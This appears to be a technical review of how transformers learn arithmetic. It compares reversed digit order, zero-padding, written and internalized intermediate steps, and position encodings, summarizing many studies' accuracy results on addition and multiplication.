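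Training on written-out steps took even fewer examples than training on reversed order. Models reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples when the format gave the digit and carry for each column, and with 1,000 when it gave more detail. But these formats averaged 64 and 281 tokens per example, compared with 15 for reversed order, which needed the fewest training tokens overall.

Reversing the answers helped pretrained models less consistently. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 1,000 examples of each task. When the answers were reversed, the largest model, Davinci, improved from 34% to 80.9% on addition but fell from 84.8% to 66.0% on subtraction. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model has to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers, although that doesn't explain why only subtraction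 got worse.

### Multiplication

Reversal helps less with multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, but the middle digits depend on many pairs of digits and on larger carries. Lee and colleagues found reversal "not particularly effective" for two-digit multiplication.

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) got much better results by combining reversed product digits with zero-padding. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. In the padded format, every factor has five digits and every product has ten, so 73866 × 1001 becomes 73866 × 01001. The model wrote each product without intermediate steps.

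| Format | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Padded | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Padded and reversed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversal alone was enough for three-digit factors but barely helped with five-digit ones. Padding alone did much better on five-digit factors, but only the two together solved all the problems in this comparison. Shen and colleagues attribute the effect of padding to keeping each digit in the same place, so that one rule covers short and long numbers. With both changes, a model trained on factors of up to 15 digits was at least 99% accurate on factors of up to 12 digits and 84% accurate on two 15-digit factors. A model trained on factors of up to 20 digits did poorly on the longest numbers.

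### How often the order can matter

The proof about plain order concerns the worst case, which *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues is too rare to explain much. If the digits in the next column to the right sum to 10 or more, that column always passes a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, it never does. The model has to look further right only when they sum to 9, and a long run of columns that sum to 9, as in 44445 + 55556 = 100001, is very unusual.

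Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten. Suppose a plain-order model has a lookahead of one, meaning that it considers only the next less significant column when it writes a digit, and assumes no carry when that column sums to 9. It would get 9% of random three-digit sums wrong. With a lookahead of two, it would get 0.45% wrong. So a model can score very well on three-digit addition without handling every carry, which leaves reversal little room to improve the average. Longer numbers create more chances for error, so for eight-digit sums the error rates would be about 29% with a lookahead of one and 3% with a lookahead of two.

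Lee and colleagues' plain-order model with dollar signs scored 97.76% on uniformly sampled sums. A lookahead of one column allows at most 91%, so the model must have used a lookahead of at least two columns on many sums.

The experiments in *Number Cookbook* used models with 0.1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on numbers of one to eight digits and also tested on longer ones. Reversal, zero-padding and the two combined all beat the ordinary format on integer and decimal addition, but none was clearly better than the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that reversal mainly helps the model line up matching digits, as padding does, and helps only a little with the calculation itself.

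That conclusion fits the dollar-sign result, where a change unrelated to carries closed most of the gap. It fits Shen and colleagues' multiplication results less well, since adding reversal to padding raised accuracy on five-digit products from 59% to 100%. The two findings are compatible if reversal matters more when carries are larger and harder to predict, as they are in multiplication.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B on their number tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model on many of the tasks. No run that also changed the number format, tokens or position encoding did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

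### A case where plain order learned faster

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, report a more direct conflict. They trained almost the same NanoGPT model, with 10.63 million parameters, on a million sums of four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They tracked the error on each digit throughout training rather than comparing only final accuracy.

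The models converged faster with plain order than with reversed order. In both orders, they learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even though the reversed format puts the units digit first. They learned the digits in the same sequence with two other arrangements of the output digits.

The explanation they propose rests on mutual information, the same quantity that the previous section used to rank output positions. Call the digits of one input number $a_1a_2a_3$ and the digits of the answer $e_0e_1e_2e_3$, from most to least significant. Let $c_{i-1}$ be the carry that column $i$ passes to the next column on the left. With uniform sampling,

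$$I(a_1;e_0)>0,\qquad I(a_i;e_j)=0 \text{ for } j>0,\qquad I(a_i;e_i\mid c_{i-1})>0.$$

The first expression means that a large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit more likely. The second means that no single input digit gives any information about the lower digits of the answer. For example, if one number ends in 9, the answer is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three numbers are random. The third means that the input digits become informative once the carry is known. If one number ends in 9 and the units column produces no carry, the other three units digits must be 0 and the answer must end in 9.

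On this account, the model first learns the strongest simple correlation, which lets it predict the thousands digit. To predict that digit well, it has to represent something about the carry from the hundreds column. This makes the hundreds digit easier to learn, and the process continues down to the lower digits. During training, the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions rose to the level in the data at the same times that the loss fell sharply. This match supports the account, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the model represents carries.

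On this account, dependency lists alone are not enough to choose a digit order. The units digit has the shortest list, with four input digits, but knowing only three of them does not help predict it. As with the first move in the path-finding task, a partly correct method does not improve the model's predictions. Plain order may have been faster here because the model sees the correct higher digits when it learns to predict the lower ones, and those digits reveal the carries.

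#### Removing the top digit

To test whether the lower digits depended on the higher ones in training, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models never learned the other three digits in either plain or reversed order, and their error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. According to the dependency lists, the change should have done no harm in reversed order, where the thousands digit comes last.

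Random targets also add noise to training, which might have caused the failure. The researchers therefore ran a control with correct answers in reversed order, but gave the model no training signal for the thousands digit. The lower digits were still near 90% error after 800,000 steps.

However, the reversed-order model still learned the units digit when the tens digit was random, so the dependence is not a strict chain from top to bottom. When the hundreds digit was random, the reversed-order model failed on the units and struggled with the tens, while a plain-order model learned both but took about five times as long. The top digit seems to matter most because it provides the only signal that doesn't depend on another digit.

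#### Sorting and changed test data

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to sort four numbers of three or four digits. A person would compare lengths first, then the leading digits, and look further only to break ties. The models learned to compare lengths early, but they learned to compare individual digits largely in parallel. They sometimes combined these skills wrongly and wrote numbers that were not in the input, such as 6582 and 6689 when the input contained 6589 and 6682.

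The final error rate on ordinary test data was 1.7%. On test lists built around pairs like 6589 and 6682, where the second digits and the last digits are in opposite orders, the models mixed up digits in this way 6.63% of the time. When both were in the same order, as in 6582 and 6689, the rate was 3.61%. Mixing disappeared when the third digits of the two numbers differed. This may be because the models found the last digit by looking for whatever followed an 8, which is ambiguous when both numbers have an 8 in third place.

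Sampling had an even larger effect. A model trained on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999 sorted similar lists perfectly but scored below 10% on lists containing one number of each length from one to four digits. Such lists are rare under uniform sampling because 90% of the numbers have four digits.

Addition models held up better on unusual inputs. One test used sums whose answers were within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, where many columns sum to 9. Reversed-order models that were at least 97% accurate on ordinary sums got 98.03% of these right with two numbers and 95.25% with four. Reversed order evidently doesn't guarantee that a model handles every carry.

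### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Training data | Main measure | Effect of reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Add two numbers of up to 3 digits | Mostly 10,000 examples or fewer, balanced by length and carries | Accuracy for a given number of examples | Fewer examples needed |
| Shen and colleagues | Multiply two numbers of up to 15 digits | 300,000 examples, balanced by length | Accuracy for each length | Large gain, mostly with padding |
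| Yang and colleagues | Add two numbers | Numbers of 1 to 8 digits | Exact answers, including on longer numbers | Better than plain, similar to padding |
| Zhao and colleagues | Add four numbers of up to 3 digits | 1 million examples, uniform | Error on each digit during training | Slower than plain |

The number of operands is one possible explanation. Adding two numbers gives 100 possible units columns and a carry of at most 1, while adding four gives 10,000 possible columns and a carry of up to 3. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with two numbers and found that models still learned the highest digits first in both orders. This result doesn't show whether plain order also trains faster with two numbers.

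Position encoding is unlikely to explain the conflict, since Lee and colleagues used absolute encodings, which number positions from the start of the text, and so did Zhao and colleagues. When Zhao and colleagues tried two relative encodings with reversed answers, the models failed to learn the units digit even after two million steps. The researchers found the same highest-first pattern when they changed the random seed, reversed the input numbers, packed several examples into one sequence or always took the most probable token. It also appeared in models with 20 million and 100 million parameters and in the pretrained model Pythia-1B after fine-tuning.

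The effect of sampling is harder to judge. Lee and colleagues trained their models on every one-digit sum many times, which gave the models a direct way to learn the units column. But their two-digit experiment used uniform samples, and the model still learned to add almost perfectly from about 1,500 examples. Neither study tried four-number addition with balanced data.

The disagreement is probably due partly to different measures of success. Lee and colleagues measured how many different examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues measured how many training steps it takes when examples are plentiful. Reversed order could require fewer examples but more training steps. Training models in both digit orders on four-number sums with a few thousand examples, and on two-number sums with a million, would show whether the amount of data or the number of operands matters more.

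### Which order to train on

For a small model trained from scratch to add two numbers, reversed order is the better choice when examples are scarce or the numbers are long. Delimiters or zero-padding are worth trying first, since they give much of the benefit and leave the answers readable. If the model is already accurate enough with padding and normal digit order, including on sums with cascading carries, there is little reason to reverse the digits. For multiplying long numbers without intermediate steps, the evidence favours both padding and reversal.

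Plain order is the better starting point when there are more than two operands and plenty of data, although the evidence comes from a single study. It is worth briefly trying both orders and recording the error on each digit. If only complete answers are scored, a model stuck on the units digit can seem to have learned nothing, because nearly all of its answers are wrong.

Pretraining exposes a model to many numbers in plain order, so plain order should be the default for fine-tuning. Reversing the digits helped GPT-3 with addition but hurt it on subtraction, and changing the format did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's results. Anyone who still wants to reverse the digits should test every operation the model has to perform, not just addition.

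With either digit order, trainers should include enough short numbers and long chains of carries in the training data, and report test accuracy on each separately. Uniformly sampled three-digit sums are a poor test of either order, because a model that looks only two columns ahead can get more than 99% of them right.

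## Deciding whether to train on intermediate steps

The middle digits are what make long products hard to write without intermediate steps. Number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits of the two factors. Column $k$ of the product then has a column sum $s_k$, an output digit $c_k$ and a carry $r_k$ to the next column:

$$s_k = a_0 b_k + a_1 b_{k-1} + \cdots + a_k b_0, \qquad 10\,r_k + c_k = s_k + r_{k-1},$$

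with $r_{-1} = 0$, any missing digit counted as 0, and $c_k$ a single digit. So $c_k$ is the last digit of the total $s_k + r_{k-1}$, and $r_k$ is the number of tens in it. For 12 × 34:

| $k$ | $s_k$ | $s_k + r_{k-1}$ | $c_k$ | $r_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The output digits, read from the bottom up, give 408.

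With two four-digit factors, the digit $c_3$ depends on ten of these small products, and a carry can be as large as 35. Writing the digits in reverse order doesn't reduce the number of products much, because the model can use the digit it just wrote to work out the carry into that digit's column only up to a multiple of ten. It has to go back another column to find the exact carry, so it still has to combine nine products for $c_3$.

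A scratchpad is a training format in which the model learns to write the intermediate steps before the answer, such as 48 + 360 before 408.

### Training with steps that disappear

A model can learn from written steps during training and store intermediate results in them when it answers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tried to keep the first benefit without the second. They write 12 × 34 with all digits reversed, as 21 × 43, and first train the model to continue with the partial products, 84 + 063, and then the answer, 804. They then delete the steps one token at a time from the left, continuing to train the model, until it writes 804 straight away. A model that has learned from written steps but no longer writes them is said to use implicit chain of thought.

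In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used this method on a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers and deleted eight tokens of the intermediate steps after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, the model got all 1,000 test problems right.

The same model trained on answers alone reached only about 1%, and neither training for 60 passes nor using a larger model with 12 layers and eight heads helped. All of these models read and wrote their digits in reversed order, so reversing the digits was not enough on its own.

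The answer-only model got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later $c_2$, but never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. Training kept adjusting the model to reduce its errors on these middle digits, but the errors stopped shrinking. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

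### How the successful model multiplies

In the two-layer model that learned from steps, heads in the first layer attend to one digit from each factor as the model reads the second factor and starts writing the answer. The model stores information about each pair at the current position. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree.

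For example, $c_2$ depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The model stores the first pair at the position of $b_0$ and the other two at the position of $b_2$. Computing $c_2$ also requires the carry from the column below. The model stores the pairs for that carry, $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, at the position of $c_0$.

Bai and colleagues checked these dependencies by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on each answer digit. The low digits of the factors affected the middle digits of the answer, as they should, in the successful model but not in the answer-only model. A linear probe also recovered the running sum, $s_k + r_{k-1}$, far more accurately from the successful model than from the answer-only model. This sum contains both the digit to write and the carry.

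The successful model also represents digits in an orderly way. Its internal vector for a digit $n$ is close to a mixture of a constant, waves that repeat every ten and every five digits, and a term that separates odd from even:

$$1,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad (-1)^n.$$

The model trained with intermediate steps represents digits as a mixture of waves, called a Fourier representation. Plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. Waves suit the task because an output digit returns to 0 after 9. In the last layer, a mixture of six terms explains a median of 99% of the variation between digits, but would explain only about 56% of random variation. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the answer-only model. They did not test whether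 a model needs this representation to multiply.

They did test whether the running sum was the missing piece. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two heads in the second layer, trained it to output the running sum at each answer digit, and added its squared error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{running sum}}.$$

With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer model reached 99% without training on any written steps. So intermediate results can help as a training signal even if they never appear as text. However, the designer has to know which quantity to supervise, which is easy for multiplication but not for most tasks.

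### Learning to multiply from answers alone

Transformers can learn multiplication from answers alone, as with Shen and colleagues' padded and reversed format, despite the title of Bai and colleagues' study. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on five-digit factors from 0% to 99.9% with three changes: more layers, reversed answers, and more examples in which the second factor has only one digit. Extra layers and more of these easier examples, without reversal, gave 64.9%. Reversal alone gave 0%, extra layers alone gave 1.6%, and the two together gave 8.7%.

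A smaller change, putting a space between digits, also had a large effect. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model on answers in plain order. Its accuracy was 1% without spaces and 89% with them in the best of three runs (the others reached 80% and 78%). They trained the version without spaces only once. They suggest that without spaces, the model has to use the same position to represent one digit and predict the next, but they haven't yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow.

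| Study | Factors in the training data | Format | Accuracy from answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 80,800 pairs, four digits | Reversed | About 1% on 4 × 4 digits |
| Deng and colleagues | 808,000 pairs, four digits | Reversed | 29% on 4 × 4 |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 1 million pairs, 0 to 9999 | Plain, padded, no spaces | 1% on 4 × 4 |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 1 million pairs, 0 to 9999 | Plain, padded, spaces | 89% on 4 × 4 |
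| Shen and colleagues | 300,000 pairs, one to five digits | Reversed, padded | 100% on 4 × 4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Five digits, with extra easy pairs | Reversed, more layers | 99.9% on 5 × 5 |

The successful runs all included some easier problems, with short factors or few carries. Deng and colleagues used only full-length numbers, and Bai and colleagues followed their set-up, which may partly explain why their answer-only models failed. But easy problems weren't enough for Satariyan and colleagues' model without spaces.

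Written steps seem more dependable than any of these changes. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached 100% accuracy in 13,000 updates with written steps, whereas the answer-only runs still made mistakes after 100,000. Steps can also make up for a lack of layers. A later paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that written steps raised a single-layer model's accuracy on multiplication with five-digit factors from 0% to 80.2%, and that reversing the digits as well raised it to 99.6%. For division, reversing the answer lowered a deeper model's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%, because long division starts from the highest digit.

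### The dispute over long-range dependency

Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependency. They say a middle digit of the product depends on many input digits, some far away, and ordinary training doesn't learn all these connections. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, calls this dependency a mirage created by writing the numbers in a single line and using a model that must connect distant digits in a fixed number of layers.

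Wei lays out the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid, with $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, so all products for the same output digit end up in the same row. At the same time, the first column passes carries to the next row. Each cell needs information only from its neighbours.

A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it then got every test product right, up to 4,096 bits. This is strong evidence that long multiplication breaks down into simple local steps, and that a network can learn such a step from small examples and repeat it thousands of times without error.

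Wei's automaton result is much weaker evidence about why transformers fail. The grid already contains every partial product, so the automaton never has to find the right pairs of digits, as the first layer does in Bai and colleagues' model. Wei also trained the automaton on the correct next state of the grid, starting from random points in the calculation. This is very thorough training on intermediate steps, and the answer-only transformers had no comparable training.

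The automaton can also run for more steps on longer numbers. It took 4,106 steps to multiply 4,096-bit numbers, while a transformer has the same number of layers for every token. The output digits still depend on distant input digits, but the information travels one cell at a time. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency, so part of the disagreement is over what that term means.

Wei gave the same grid to small two-layer transformers, testing up to three position settings (none, absolute or relative). The transformers learned single steps perfectly, but when Wei applied them repeatedly to grids larger than those in training, accuracy fell to 0%. A better layout therefore wasn't enough to make these transformers work on larger grids. However, they had only 6,625 parameters, and all of Wei's experiments used binary numbers, so the result may not hold for larger models or decimal digits.

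Theory also suggests that the difficulty isn't only a matter of layout. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study idealized transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position. They prove that the number of written steps needed to compute the middle bit of a product grows at least in proportion to the length of the factors, whatever the position encoding. The school method needs about $N^2$ steps for $N$-digit factors, but they found a scheme that needs only about $N \log N$.

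The proof concerns the worst case as numbers grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out multiplying numbers of a fixed length without intermediate steps. But it suggests that a transformer of fixed depth can't do arbitrarily long calculations internally. Wei's automaton doesn't avoid this problem, since it also needs more steps for longer numbers.

### When to keep the steps

Written steps are the safer choice when inputs vary in length, when mistakes have serious consequences, or when someone has to check the work. Each step still has to be small enough for the model. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained two six-layer models to write out all the partial products and then add them in a single step. For 983 × 43, one model got all six partial products right but wrote their total as 43992 instead of 42269.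 The better model scored only 11.2% on multiplication.

Kasliwal proposes adding two terms at a time but didn't test this. Bai and colleagues had already used a similar format, with a running total after each new partial product. Kasliwal's results come from one random seed, but the error is easy to interpret because the failed step is visible.

### When to remove them

Removing the steps makes sense for a narrow, high-volume task with inputs of known length, especially if another program can check the answers with little compute. For multiplication with nine-digit factors, the steps take 246 tokens, and Deng and colleagues' model ran 11 times faster without them. The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. GSM8K, in the table below, is a set of grade-school word problems.

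| Model and task | Steps written | Steps removed gradually | No steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 74% | 31% | 28% |

For Phi-3, removing the steps eliminated nearly all of their benefit, so it is worth measuring this loss on word problems before choosing the faster format. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) also reports that models with internalized steps generalize poorly to inputs unlike their training data.

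The training is slow and fragile. On seven-digit factors, training failed when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of eight. On nine-digit factors, one of two runs that differed only in random seed never recovered after its steps were deleted. Deng and colleagues had to reset the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) after each deletion, and they occasionally deleted extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. Deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning.

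Deleting tokens in larger and larger groups may make the schedule faster. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this method to cut the number of stages from $k-1$ to $\log_2 k$ on a task in which the model decides whether $k$ chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s.

Training can also remove only some of the steps. GPT-2 Small couldn't internalize all the steps for multiplying eleven-digit numbers, but with some of them removed it was still over 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

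### What a reader loses

When Kasliwal's model got 983 × 43 wrong, its written steps showed that it had multiplied correctly but made a mistake in the addition. A model with internalized steps would have given only the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues needed attention maps, probes and altered inputs to recover part of what written steps would have shown, even though they were studying a two-layer model on a task with a known method.

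Developers can also be less sure that the hidden computation follows the steps used in training. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites several studies in which hidden reasoning turned into shortcuts that were hard to interpret. *SIM-CoT* (2025) offers a partial remedy for models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It trains a second network, called a decoder, to translate each vector into the corresponding written step. Developers can use the decoder to look for the step that went wrong. The training also improved accuracy, by 8.2% for one vector-based method on GPT-2.

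A simpler precaution is to save the version of the model that still writes its steps and rerun disputed problems on it. Its steps can show how the faster model should have reached an answer, but not how that model arrived at a different one.

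## Choosing position encodings and number tokens

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides addition into finding the digits that belong in the same column and then adding them to the carry. The adding is easier to learn, since two digits and a carry can combine in only 200 ways. Finding the digits gets harder as numbers get longer. When models trained on sums of up to 10 digits had to add 11-digit numbers, they often used a digit next to the correct one. Carries made little difference to how often the models went wrong.

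A digit token doesn't include its place value. The 2 in 128 means twenty and the 2 in 204 means two hundred, but both enter the model as the same token. The model can tell them apart only by their positions.

### Ways of marking position

An absolute encoding adds a vector $p_i$ to the token at position $i$. Designers either compute these vectors from a fixed pattern of sine waves or let the model learn them in training.

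A relative encoding adjusts the attention score between two positions according to the distance between them. ALiBi, for example, subtracts an amount proportional to the distance, so nearby tokens tend to get more attention. FIRE scales the distance by the current position, then passes the result through a small learned network. The scaling keeps the network's input within the range seen in training, even on longer texts.

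Rotary encoding (RoPE), the usual choice in large language models, is also relative. To compute an attention score, a model compares a query vector $q$ at the current position $n$ with a key vector $k$ at an earlier position $t$. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_n$ is the rotation for position $n$, the score (up to a constant) is

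$$(R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top R_{t-n}\, k = \sum_i r_i \cos(\delta\theta_i - \psi_i), \qquad \delta = t-n.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle that pair $i$ rotates per position, and $r_i$ and $\psi_i$ depend on the two vectors. The positions affect the score only through the distance $\delta$, so shifting both tokens by ten positions does not change the score.

A model can also work without position encoding. Causal attention still gives it some information about order, because the first token can attend only to itself and the tenth can attend to ten tokens.

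### Why a rule fails on a longer sum

Many studies of longer sums reverse the digits of every number, so 128 + 367 = 495 becomes 821 + 763 = 594, and 5128 + 2367 = 7495 becomes 8215 + 7632 = 5947. To write the first digit of either reversed answer, the model has to find the units digits, 8 and 7.

| Input | Positions of the 8 and the 7 | Position of the equals sign | Distance back from the equals sign |
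|---|---|---|---|
| 821 + 763 = | 1 and 5 | 8 | 7 and 3 |
| 8215 + 7632 = | 1 and 6 | 10 | 9 and 4 |

Suppose a model has trained only on three-digit sums and has learned a rule for each absolute position. At position 10, its rule is to write the hundreds digit of the answer, using the digits at positions 3 and 7. In the longer sum, position 10 is the equals sign, where the model should write the units digit, 5. Positions 3 and 7 now hold a 1 and a 6, so the rule gives 7.

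A rule based on distance fails in the same way. In every column of a three-digit sum, the matching digits are 7 and 3 places back, and counting back 7 and 3 places from position 10 leads to the same 1 and 6. For two $n$-digit numbers the distances are $2n+1$ and $n$, so they grow with the number of digits. Training on many lengths rules out these two simple rules, but the model then has to learn how the distances change with length, and it may learn this only for the lengths it has seen.

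### Labelling the columns

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports that early models handled numbers only slightly longer than those in training, with one group going from 8 digits to 9 and another from 10 to 11. Index hints, which are letters that label the columns, then allowed models trained on 30 digits to handle 45. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the model can find a digit by its letter. But hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple training time and memory.

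Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed digits, FIRE and randomized positions. With randomized positions, each training example gets increasing position numbers drawn from a range longer than any test input. A short sum might occupy positions 3, 8, 15 and so on, so the model has already trained on high position numbers before it is tested on longer sums. They trained a model with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs was over 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. Without index hints, none of the encodings they tested generalized to longer sums.

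The other runs were much less reliable. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and added numbers of familiar lengths without error, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely, even between runs that differed only in their initial weights or the order of the training data. Accuracy on familiar lengths therefore can't show which run will generalize. Whether a remedy helped also depended on what it was combined with. Randomized positions helped FIRE but hurt KerpleLog, another relative encoding.

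*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) moves the column labels from the text into the position vectors. Its Abacus embeddings give all units digits one vector, all tens digits the next, and so on. In training, the numbering starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so short numbers also train the vectors that long numbers need. The training set had 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, which trained vectors up to about position 120. The models could add 120-digit numbers, but going much further would require a wider range of starting values.

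Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed a similar method, which gives digits of equal place value the same position number. They reverse only the answer and pad the numbers with zeros, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. If the numbering starts at 6, the digits of each operand get 6, 7, 8, and the digits of the answer get 8, 7, 6, 5.

| Study | Method | Longest numbers in training | Test length | Accuracy |
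|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | No position encoding | 30 digits | 34 | 99.2% (median) |
| Cho and colleagues | Absolute encoding, random start | 30 | 34 | 98.3% (median) |
| Cho and colleagues | Index hints, no position encoding | 30 | 45 | 95.2% (median) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints, FIRE, randomized positions | 40 | 100 | Over 98% (best of 10) |
| McLeish and colleagues | Abacus, standard transformer | 20 | Up to 100 | 92.9% (mean) |
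| McLeish and colleagues | Abacus, looped transformer | 20 | Up to 100 | 99.1% (mean) |
| Cho and colleagues | Position coupling, one layer | 30 | 200 | 95.7% (median) |
| Cho and colleagues | Position coupling, three layers | 30 | 200 | 98.0% (median) |

The looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and feeds the input back in each time. For Cho and colleagues' models, the test length is the longest at which accuracy stayed above 95%. Their position table ended soon after 200, so position coupling might have worked at longer lengths.

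The results still depended on the rest of the format. With position coupling, a one-layer model's accuracy on 200-digit sums fell to 5.6% without reversal and to 0% without zero-padding. More layers didn't always help. Six-layer models had a median accuracy of 68.3% at 200 digits, although the best of them were nearly perfect. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only on lengths seen in training.

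Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these successes in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They prove that an idealized attention head can generalize to longer inputs if each output token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and those tokens are close together. Reversed addition meets the first condition because each output digit depends on only a few earlier tokens, however long the numbers are. It fails the second because matching digits get further apart as the numbers get longer, but position coupling gives those digits nearby position numbers.

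Position coupling requires the designer to know in advance which tokens match. Golowich and colleagues partly remove this requirement by training the model to predict each token's position number as well as the token. This extends the method to tasks where the matches depend on the input.

### Why relative rules transfer

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied a simpler task, in which a single attention head copies the token a fixed number of places back. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When the target was one place back, the head with rotary encoding was 100% accurate at 12 tokens and 83% accurate at 48. With learned absolute encoding, accuracy fell to about 7% beyond the training lengths, compared with 5% for guessing.

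The rotary score explains the first result. It contains no term for the length of the sequence, so a head that learns to look one place back does the same in a longer sequence, provided that none of the new distances scores higher. Accuracy still falls slowly because attention weights must sum to 1 and more tokens share them. In a sequence of $L$ tokens, the target gets a weight of about

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r},$$

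where $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's.

With a learned absolute encoding, training on 16-token inputs does not train the vector for position 17. The trained head kept attending to some position within the training range, wherever the target was. After training, Singh and colleagues tried stretching the table of vectors, reusing the last vector and rescaling the position numbers, but accuracy stayed at chance.

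Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, ask when an encoding can produce the required rule at all. They consider one head that uses only position and ignores what the tokens are. For a relative encoding to transfer a rule, they prove that two conditions must hold (for score patterns with a single highest point):

- The distance to the target must settle on one value for almost all of the new positions. Copying the first half of a text into the second half fails here, because the distance grows with the text.
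- The encoding must be able to give that distance the highest score. ALiBi can't do this for a token in the middle, because its score changes in a straight line with distance and so peaks at one end.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, models using ALiBi were consistently about 97% accurate when the target was one place back but only 11% to 13% accurate when it was two places back.

The worked sum above fails the first condition, since its distances are $n$ and $2n+1$. However, Han and colleagues exclude addition from their theorem, because the targets in addition depend on the tokens as well as their positions. A model can sometimes use the tokens to avoid the problem. Index hints probably work for this reason, since a head can attend to the letter b regardless of its distance.

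### When rotary encoding hurts

With rotary encoding, a learned rule transfers only if the distance between the tokens it relates stays the same. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that longer numbers create distances, and therefore rotations, that did not occur in training. One remedy, used in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026), is to sample position numbers at random during training so that test positions stay within the range used in training.

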